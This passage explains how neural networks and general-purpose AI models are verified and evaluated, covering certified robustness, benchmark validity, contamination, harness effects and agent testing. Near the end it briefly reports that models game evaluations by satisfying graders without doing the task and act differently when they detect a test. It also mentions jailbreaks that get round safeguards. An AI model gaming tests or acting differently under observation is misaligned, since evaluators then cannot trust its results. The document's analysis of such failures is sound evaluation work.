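Verifiers have bugs too. The organisers recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools. α,β-CROWN had one and Vibecheck had none. The organisers can catch a false proof if another tool finds a valid counterexample, or if the set's authors built in a known answer. Otherwise, it can go unnoticed. ACT reported that all 200 transformer properties held, while the overall winner could prove only 123. ACT may have had a better method for these networks, but a tool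 that always answered "robust" would have received the same score. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

A proof about a neural network can also fail to hold in practice because of rounding. Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. An input very close to the boundary between two classes can therefore be assigned to one class in the proof and to the other when the program runs.

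### Certified accuracy

Researchers summarise robustness proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. The metric requires correct classification because a network that always outputs "no pedestrian" is robust on every image.

One of the competition's contributors trained networks to be easy to certify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

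| Network | e | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

In the first two rows, the wide network looks less robust, but this may only mean that it is harder to verify. If every timed-out image were correct and robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%, so we can't tell from these figures which is more robust.

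Each certificate covers the neighbourhood of one test image, and a new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of them. If the test images are a random sample of future ones, 66.0% estimates the share of future images that the standard network will classify correctly and robustly, to within about one percentage point at 95% confidence. Certified accuracy is therefore a statistical estimate based on guarantees for individual images. The estimate may no longer hold if the camera or the city changes, although the certificates for the test images remain true.

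The neighbourhoods also leave out most of what goes wrong on a road. *Science of Safe AI* notes that research on attacks usually limits the size of the pixel changes, while practical disturbances come from rain, fog or people altering the scene. Fog changes most pixels in an image by far more than 2/255, so a certificate for e = 2/255 does not cover it.

Some of the competition's queries use more meaningful changes. One set tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set attaches a second network that generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, so the verifier can check a range of distances using five inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The winner settled 20 of those 21 queries, proving 8 and refuting 12. The proofs apply to generated pictures, so they support a claim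 about real roads only if the generator's pictures include everything relevant that a real camera would see.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the network's internals. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image changes the mix of noisy copies only slightly, so a class with a large majority keeps its majority.

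In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how large a change the vote can withstand. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning class would get a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve that has a share p of the area to its left. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the brightness values.

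Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it from a sample. If the network classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies as "pedestrian", the reasoning used for failure-free tests shows that p is at least 99.3%, with 99.9% confidence. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, R is 0.62. If the network classifies all of 100,000 copies the same way, p is at least 99.993% and R rises to 0.95, so testing a hundred times as many copies increases R by only about half.

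An R of 0.62 would allow one brightness value to change by 62% of its range. If all 3,072 values in a small photograph change by the same amount, each can change by fewer than three of its 255 steps.

At 99.9% confidence, sampling produces a false certificate for at most one image in 1,000 on average, so a team that certifies 10,000 images could expect up to ten false ones. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network, so a car would have to run the vote on every frame, and a vote over a limited sample of copies could occasionally give the wrong result. More noise increases R for the same majority, but it can also hide the pedestrian.

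### Aircraft collision avoidance

Proofs about neural networks are most useful when the inputs are few and each has a clear meaning. For example, researchers have built a version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, from 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, such as a sharp left turn or "clear of conflict".

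Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write a requirement for a whole region of situations, not just the neighbourhood of one example. For example, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Guy Katz and colleagues published ten such requirements in 2017. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

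In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds per combination, proving 139 and refuting 47. A deliberately simple tool that never splits cases settled only 49.5%.

Each of the 139 proofs covers every combination of the five numbers in its region, which no number of simulated flights could do. The 47 counterexamples are also useful, because an engineer can look at each encounter and decide whether the network or the requirement is wrong.

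But each property concerns a single decision. The proofs do not show that a series of advisories will keep two aircraft apart, that the aircraft will follow them, or that the sensors will report the right positions. A network could also satisfy all ten properties and give bad advice in a situation that none of them covers.

### Coverage of an operational design domain

Engineers still need simulations to investigate those questions, and they need to know whether they have simulated enough kinds of encounter. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. A team can measure how much of the ODD its tests cover by dividing the range of each condition into bins and reporting the share of bins that contain at least one test.

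The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for data that are complete and also representative, meaning that conditions appear in the data as often as the ODD prescribes. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P × ln(P / Q),

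where P is the share of cases that should fall in a bin and Q is the share that does. D is 0 if the two match everywhere. Suppose 25% of encounters should have the other aircraft well below, 50% at a similar altitude and 25% well above, but the data contain 5%, 90% and 5%. All three bins contain data, so coverage is 100%. D is 0.51, which Stefani and colleagues would rate as a fail, since their limit is 0.50.

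The pattern was similar in 1.97 million rows of data from simulated encounters, for a network that advises aircraft to climb or descend. The data filled 90% of the bins for relative altitude, but D was 1.04. In most encounters, the two aircraft were within 500 feet of each other in altitude, while the ODD extends to 2,800 feet.

A second measure, Cramér's V, was 0.17 for the same altitude data, which counts as "good". The two figures can't both follow from the paper's formulas, because a V of 0.17 would limit the divergence D to about 0.3. The reported divergence seems more believable because it agrees with the strong concentration visible in the data. Stefani and colleagues also tried the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution, but with so many rows it rejected even data that matched almost perfectly.

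A poor match can be acceptable when a team is looking for failures. Encounters at similar altitudes are the dangerous ones, so the team has good reason to simulate more of them. To estimate a failure rate, however, the team must match the real frequencies or correct for the difference. The target Stefani and colleagues chose, a normal distribution, was itself an assumption based on expert judgement, not flight records.

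Checking one condition at a time can also miss combinations, such as two aircraft at the same altitude with five seconds left before a collision. Stefani and colleagues use a separate check for pairs of conditions. For a pedestrian detector, even listing the conditions is difficult, because they include weather, clothing, posture and anything else that might cause detection errors.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

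A system in use may encounter conditions that its tests did not cover. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish several cases, using the example of a car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD) of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the network may not have learned it from the few examples in its training data. Faults can also make inputs unfamiliar, as when a worn camera mounting starts to vibrate.

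An out-of-distribution detector scores how familiar each input looks and raises an alarm if the score is below a cutoff. Researchers commonly report two metrics:

- **AUROC** is the AUC-ROC described earlier, with familiar inputs as the positive cases. Guessing gives 50%.
- **FPR95** is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar when the cutoff lets 95% of familiar inputs through. Lower is better.

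AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all possible cutoffs, but a car has to use one. Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 20%, meaning that a cutoff that accepts 95% of familiar frames also accepts 20% of unfamiliar ones. If 1,000 of a million camera frames are unfamiliar, the detector catches 800 of them and misses 200. It also raises 49,950 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine. A car that braked at every alarm would be unusable, and a stricter limit on false alarms would let more unfamiliar frames through.

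Both metrics also depend on which unfamiliar inputs the testers choose. A detector that easily tells street scenes from handwritten digits may still classify fog as familiar. The network may also read a new sign correctly and miss an ordinary pedestrian, so detecting unfamiliar inputs is not the same as detecting mistakes. If the alarm is meant to prevent accidents, the team should also measure how many of the network's dangerous mistakes trigger it and whether it comes early enough for the car to stop.

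## Judging whether tests of general-purpose AI models show limits or only strengths

A pedestrian detector has a single task, so its testers can agree on what counts as a miss. A general-purpose AI model can write code, summarise contracts and play games, and nobody can list everything people will ask it to do. Evaluators test such models mostly with benchmarks, and then have to judge from the scores how well a model would do on tasks they did not test.

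### Why a failure proves less than a success

Success on a test problem shows that a model can solve it under those conditions, but failure may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators gave it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a model to perform as well as it can, and doing it poorly makes the model look less capable than it is.

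ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official test software. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and, in long games, also dropped the oldest moves from its record. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of dropping them, the model scored 38.3%. The first score was therefore not the model's limit, and a better setup might raise the second score too.

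A model's failure on a test is stronger evidence of a limit when evaluators have worked harder to get the model to succeed. They can try other prompts and tools, allow more attempts, and test the parts of a task separately. If the score stops rising, it is more likely to reflect a real limit, though somebody may still find a method the evaluators didn't think of.

A model may pass a test through luck, a memorised answer or a mistake in grading. Success on one task is also weak evidence that the model can do others, even easier ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that leading models could answer expert questions in physics but still struggled to count the objects in a photograph. A person who can answer such questions can almost certainly count the objects too.

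One harmful answer proves that a model can produce harmful answers, but a developer who finds none in a thousand safety tests has not shown that it can't. If the thousand prompts are a random sample of normal use, the formula for failure-free demands gives 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers in normal use is below 0.3%. That bound does not apply to attackers, who choose their prompts deliberately and can keep trying. Even if each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

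One example is enough to show that a model can write a working program, but the claim that a model cannot help someone make a weapon covers every prompt, every tool and any number of attempts. Developers also have an incentive to elicit a model's best coding performance, because they want to advertise a high score. Their incentive is the opposite for dangerous capabilities, which are easier to miss when elicitation is weak.

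### Whether the benchmark measures what its name suggests

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which shares its main title with the AI ethics paper mentioned earlier. For each benchmark, their 29 reviewers recorded what ability its creators wanted to measure, which tasks they chose to represent it, how they scored the answers and what they concluded.

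About 78% of the papers defined the ability they meant to measure, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even on a fairly large benchmark of 500 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a one-point lead over another model may be luck.

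In their review, Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems whose creators wanted to measure informal reasoning. A model needs to read the problem, work out the steps and do the arithmetic, so a low score could come from a weakness in any of the three. A high score could come from memory, since models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind. The reviewers accept GSM8K as a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but ask for more clarity when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

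The choice of questions can also hide a weakness. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses AIME problems can't show how well a model handles awkward numbers.

The review's percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only papers from leading academic conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks that companies publish themselves.

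### Memorised answers and faulty grading

A benchmark can test a realistic skill and still give misleading scores. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, each from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the old code, and must change the code to pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

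The first is faulty grading. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its older models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one. Three experts had checked every problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024, but they missed these flaws.

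The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Progress had slowed to six points in six months, which may have been largely due to the limits of the tests, though it could look like a limit of the models.

The second reason is contamination, where a model's training data included the test problems or their answers. Every model OpenAI examined, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

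Faulty tests lower a score and memory raises it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. OpenAI's audit doesn't estimate how many points memory added, so nobody can correct the old scores by subtracting them. This affects safety decisions as well as marketing, because OpenAI tracks the abilities being tested under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities.

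OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, "Flawed". According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation runs only 484 of the 500 problems and significantly upgraded its test software in February 2026. If a newer model tested after the upgrade scores higher than an older one tested before it, the software may explain part of the difference.

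### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that its scores no longer separate them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the yearly contest on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, which leaves less than nine points for a better system to gain.

As with the pedestrian detector, a test can show a model's limits only if it could produce a result that counts against the model. If every leading model scores 99% on a benchmark, the benchmark is very unlikely to give any of them a poor result, so another 99% is almost no evidence of where their limits lie. The benchmark can still serve as a regression test.

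A perfect score does not mean that a model has every ability the benchmark's name suggests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% but does not treat it as proof of artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, and as efficiently. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks.

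### Reporting only the best results

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta tested in the month before it released Llama 4.

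The researchers tested how much repeated entries could help by entering two identical copies of one of their own models. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce a gap this size. A company that publishes only the higher score therefore gets a better rank by chance.

The advantage grows with the number of entries. If the margins are 95% margins of error and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so choosing among them could also have found one that users really did prefer, but a reader who sees only the winning score can't tell how much of the gain is due to luck.

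Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena data could raise a model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to its organisers, so they had an interest in the outcome. The experiment with identical copies does not depend on their motives, though, and anyone allowed to enter two copies could repeat it. They mainly recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions.

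Companies also choose what to show when they launch a model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting but compared it with Fable at its maximum setting, which can make Fable look expensive. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model stepped in. Those nine are 7.4% of the tasks, so including them could change Fable's score by several points in either direction.

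### One model, two setups

ARC Prize ran GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers. Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with a "provider adapter", according to results thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Testing cost $24,200 with the standard harness, compared with $4,100 with the adapter.

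The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models: it preserves their hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's results for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, show how much this matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
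|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort, so the harness made more difference than the effort setting. The benchmark is saturated for this model with the adapter but far from saturated with the standard harness.

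The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, the benchmark's co-founder, rules out any harness designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost. This seems reasonable, because a customer can benefit from a general memory feature but not from software that only plays the benchmark's games.

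GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter are both correct. The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a customer with access to OpenAI's features might get. The higher score matters more for misuse, because an attacker will use whichever setup works best. Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's official test, so comparing that with Astra's 99.9% would mix the effects of a new model and a new harness. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

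### Counting guesses

Two people can also reach different conclusions from the same answers by choosing different metrics. Accuracy gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Yet a confident wrong answer may harm a user much more than "I don't know" would.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing separately. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives an answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

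Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, one with a hallucination rate of 60% and the other 5%. Their accuracy is the same, but the first gives 24 wrong answers and the second gives two. A user who cannot check the answers should strongly prefer the second.

The hallucination rate alone is not enough either. A model that always replied "I don't know" would have a perfect rate of 0% and be useless. A model that knows more can also have a worse rate and still make fewer mistakes. On 100 questions, a model with 95 right answers and a rate of 60% gives three wrong answers, while a model with 50 right answers and a rate of 10% gives five. The metric also counts lucky guesses as right answers, so it can't distinguish them from knowledge. It is safest to report right answers, wrong answers and refusals together.

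### One success in ten attempts, or ten in ten

Models often give different results when they repeat a task, so evaluators may allow several attempts. Some count a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and others only if all k succeed. For a success rate of p and independent attempts, the probabilities are

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^k and P(all) = p^k.

If a model has a 90% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts, it is almost certain to succeed at least once, because the chance of ten failures is one in 10 billion. The chance that it succeeds all ten times is only 35%. From the same data, an advertiser could use the first result to present the model as nearly perfect, and a critic could use the second to say that it usually fails.

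The independence assumption matters a great deal. An average of 90% could also come from a model that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the other one:

| What produces the 90% average | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt at any task has a 90% chance | 99.99999999% | 35% |
| The model always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest | 90% | 90% |

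The remedies differ too. Trying again helps the first model, provided that somebody can recognise the right answer. It never helps the second.

Both metrics appear in reports on current models. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, mentions that GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks in a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) within four attempts. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a 70% success rate per attempt would produce that figure, but the model would solve only 24% of tasks on all four attempts.

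The IBTimes article reports a result on the stricter metric, with GPT-6.2 Astra answering 62.5% of the questions in a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts. The share of correct attempts could be anywhere from 62.5%, if the model never answered the other questions correctly, to 92.5%, if it got each of those right four times out of five.

The appropriate metric depends on what happens to the failures. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard nine bad proofs and keep the tenth, so one success is enough. An attacker who can retry also needs only one. A company that lets a model pay invoices without supervision needs every payment to be right.

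The looser metric is also useful for finding limits. Bean and colleagues describe an evaluation in which the best results came from outputs that the model rarely produced. The model could solve the tasks but was unlikely to, and a single attempt would usually not distinguish this from being unable to solve them.

### How much testing is enough for an agent

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as searching files, running programs or sending messages. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that no adequacy criterion for testing agents is widely accepted. Statement coverage can be as uninformative for agents as it is for neural networks.

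The final answer may not reveal a failure. For example, a bank's agent might approve a loan for a customer who deserves it but skip the identity check. A tester who looks only at the decision will record a pass. To find the failure, the tester needs the trajectory, the record of the agent's reasoning, its actions and what it observed after each one. The tester also needs an oracle that can judge trajectories, even though there may be many acceptable ways to process the same loan.

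Testers can't try every trajectory an agent might take. An agent that chooses one of five tools at each of 40 steps has about 10^28 possible sequences of tools, before counting what it writes to each tool or what the tools return. The agent may also act differently when it receives the same request again. If it skips a required identity check in 5% of runs, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the problem, and testers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

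Huo and colleagues suggest measuring coverage of behaviour instead of code. Testers could record which patterns of tool use, kinds of request, memory states and ways of delegating work their tests include, as well as the effects on files and databases. For the five tools, a simple version would require tests to include every pair of consecutive tool calls. A team could cover them all, since there are only 25. But full coverage would not show that the agent had used the tools properly, and a fault might depend on something that happened 30 steps earlier.

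These are proposals, and Huo and colleagues offer no evidence yet that higher coverage of this kind helps testers find more faults. Code coverage and neuron coverage both looked plausible before researchers compared them with fault detection. For now, teams rely on judgement to choose unusual cases, group similar requests, review a sample of trajectories and set a tolerable failure rate. In the open-source agent projects that Huo and colleagues cite, only 7% to 8% of tests address security, performance or other qualities beyond basic function.

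One checklist for organisations includes acceptance criteria that cover repeated runs, a full rehearsal in a copy of the real environment, human review of high-stakes decisions and a way to undo mistakes. These measures limit the damage from problems the tests missed, but they don't make the tests adequate.

### From test results to release decisions

Developers of the most capable models use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's framework defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, with "Critical" above "High". In its report on GPT-6.2, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged that Astra and Sol both met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. Astra was also the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

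OpenAI still released both models after they crossed a threshold, but added what it describes as its strongest safeguards yet. The decision then depended on whether attackers could get round those safeguards, and a claim that they cannot has the weaker kind of support. OpenAI found in testing that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

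A developer also has to decide what to do when the tests are inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This approach does not treat a failure to demonstrate the danger as proof of safety, but it means some harmless models will get restrictions they do not need. A company that waited for a test to demonstrate the danger before adding safeguards would avoid those restrictions, but it could release a dangerous model without protection if weak elicitation failed to reveal the danger.

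Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, for example by satisfying the grader without doing the task. They can also behave differently when they detect a test.

Even a test run honestly may predict ordinary use poorly. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the safety report's finding that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance. Real users write vaguer requests than benchmark authors do, connect models to unfamiliar software and may not notice a wrong answer. A company that wants a model to process its invoices will learn more by testing it on a few hundred past invoices than by consulting a public leaderboard, provided the test uses the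 same software, instructions and human checks that the company will use afterwards.

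## Comparing the growth of verification with the growth of systems

A test on past invoices is manageable because it covers one model doing one job, but many people doubt that checking can keep up with software as a whole. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, runs a £59 million programme on this problem. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI agents now write software far faster than human engineers can, but "our ability to verify whether that software is correct has not kept up".

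Whether this gap is growing depends on the measure. One can compare the amount of proved code with the amount in use, the cost of proving code with the cost of writing it, or the time needed to gather evidence about a version with the time until the next version replaces it.

### The size of verified systems

The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C code when its developers published their proof in 2009. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) puts the kernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines now and a mainstream operating system at tens of millions, roughly a thousand times as many.

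*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives figures for seL4 and the CompCert compiler. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe a recent proof they wrote with AI agents for xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used for teaching.

| System | Year | Lines of code | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 2009 | 6,000 | 32,000 |
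| seL4 | 2009 | 8,700 | 165,000 written by hand |
| xv6 | 2026 | 6,657 | 1.6 million |

By lines of code, xv6 is smaller than seL4 was 17 years earlier, but its proof covers more in some ways. It accounts for eight processor cores running at once, a file system and sudden power failures, while seL4's main proof still applies only to a single core. The xv6 proof also applies to the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But seL4 has a proof that it can keep one program's secrets from another, and xv6 has no such proof.

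Lines of code are also a poor measure of how many people rely on a component. In August 2026 Runtime Verification, a formal methods company, announced a proof about Binder, a Linux driver that Android uses on three billion devices. The proof shows that the code that unpacks incoming messages never panics (stops with a fatal error), whatever bytes a program sends it. This code is a tiny part of Linux, but it's a sensible part to prove first because attackers control those bytes. The proof doesn't show that the code unpacks every message correctly.

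For neural networks, the size gap is larger. The biggest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 1,300 times as many. Leading developers mostly don't publish the sizes of their current models, so outsiders can't calculate the current ratio. Even a successful robustness proof for one of these models would not show that the model behaves well in general.

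### The cost of a proof

Figures for the effort spent on seL4 differ because they cover different work. The proof that the C code meets its specification took 11 person-years. Reusable tools and proof libraries bring the total to about 20. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives about 25 for everything, including the design and the code.

The xv6 project took 102 days, including the time to build its proof framework. If both authors worked every day, they proved about 33 lines of code per person-day. At 220 working days a year, seL4's 20 person-years come to about two lines per person-day. The difference, a factor of about 16, is too large to dismiss, but the comparison is rough because the kernels and theorems differ, the xv6 team could build on years of other people's research, and the calculation leaves out the cost of running the AI.

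Counting lines of proof per line of code would make xv6, the newer project, look far less efficient than seL4, with a ratio of 240 compared with 19. The xv6 ratio is higher partly because the agents often wrote out every step. Nobody has to read these proofs, and explicit proofs are faster to check than ones that make the checker search.

microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on Gernot Heiser's blog, calls the proof-to-code ratio meaningless because it ignores how much the proof establishes. A better guide is the length of the specification. A 2015 study of seL4 and other large projects found that the size of a proof grows with roughly the square of the size of the statement it proves. seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long as that of another verified system, SeKVM, which would predict 8.3 times as much proof. The actual figure is 6.9. A third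 system, CertiKOS, has a shorter specification than SeKVM and four times as much proof, so this is at best a tendency.

Proving seL4's 8,700 lines took 11 person-years. If the effort per line stayed constant, proving 10 million lines would take about 13,000 person-years. If the specification grew in proportion to the code and the effort grew with the square of the specification's size, it would take about 15 million person-years. Neither figure is a forecast, but the difference shows why engineers want to divide a large system into parts that they can prove separately.

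Heiser argued in the same post that this would not help much with seL4, where almost everything depends on everything else. He did not expect anyone to verify a system really like seL4 at significantly lower cost any time soon. The xv6 result, about 17 months later, counts against that prediction, though xv6 is a simpler kernel not designed for high performance.

### Why interactions outgrow parts

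A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts. Each part could affect n − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice. If failures can depend on any group of parts, there are 2^n groups, because each part is either in the group or out of it. (This includes the empty group and the single parts.)

| Parts | Pairs | Groups of any size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | about 1 million |
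| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 10^30 |

Doubling a system from 20 parts to 40 multiplies the number of pairs of parts by roughly four and the number of possible groups by roughly a million. Suppose a phone's spoken directions stop only when the map, a Bluetooth headset and the battery saver are all running. Each of the three can pass its own tests, and so can each pair.

Siemens EDA warns in *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* that a product can fail when hardware, software and power management interact under real conditions, even if every block of its chip is correct, with full test coverage and successful proofs.

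Functional verification means checking, mostly before manufacture, that a chip design behaves as intended. It took roughly half of project time among the 604 participants in Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*. Yet only 5% of those making custom chips said that the first manufactured version was good enough for production, compared with 14.4% in 2024. Harry Foster, who presents the results, cautions that they do not establish a cause. Many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, so part of the fall could reflect who answered. In 2024 the organisers also changed how they recruit participants, which makes older figures a poor baseline.

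Designers can reduce the number of interactions by restricting which parts may communicate. In LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, modules can communicate only through channels the designer set up in advance. If each of 40 modules has three channels, there are 60 direct connections to check instead of 780. Most components in one example system have fewer than 500 lines of code, and Heiser reports that automatic verification of such components looks feasible in early trials. Problems can still pass along a chain of modules, or through something they share, such as the power supply.

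### How soon the evidence arrives

Evidence about a version of a system is most useful while people are still running that version. When seL4's developers added a new way for programs to reply to requests, re-verifying the system took about a person-year. A version of seL4 with stricter control over processor time was still unproved in March 2026, and Heiser expected the proof in 2027.

AI agents have shortened this delay for xv6. Even a small change to its source code can alter instructions and addresses throughout the compiled kernel, which breaks many proofs. Each time Kaashoek and Zeldovich made such a change, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. They doubt that human proof engineers would want to repair the proofs after every recompilation.

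General-purpose AI models have no comparable procedure. Evaluators can run a benchmark on a new model within days, but they have no agreed standard for adequate evidence, so nobody can say how long it takes to gather. Evidence from months of ordinary use will often describe a model that its developer has already replaced. OpenAI, for example, went from GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

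### Why the gap may be widening

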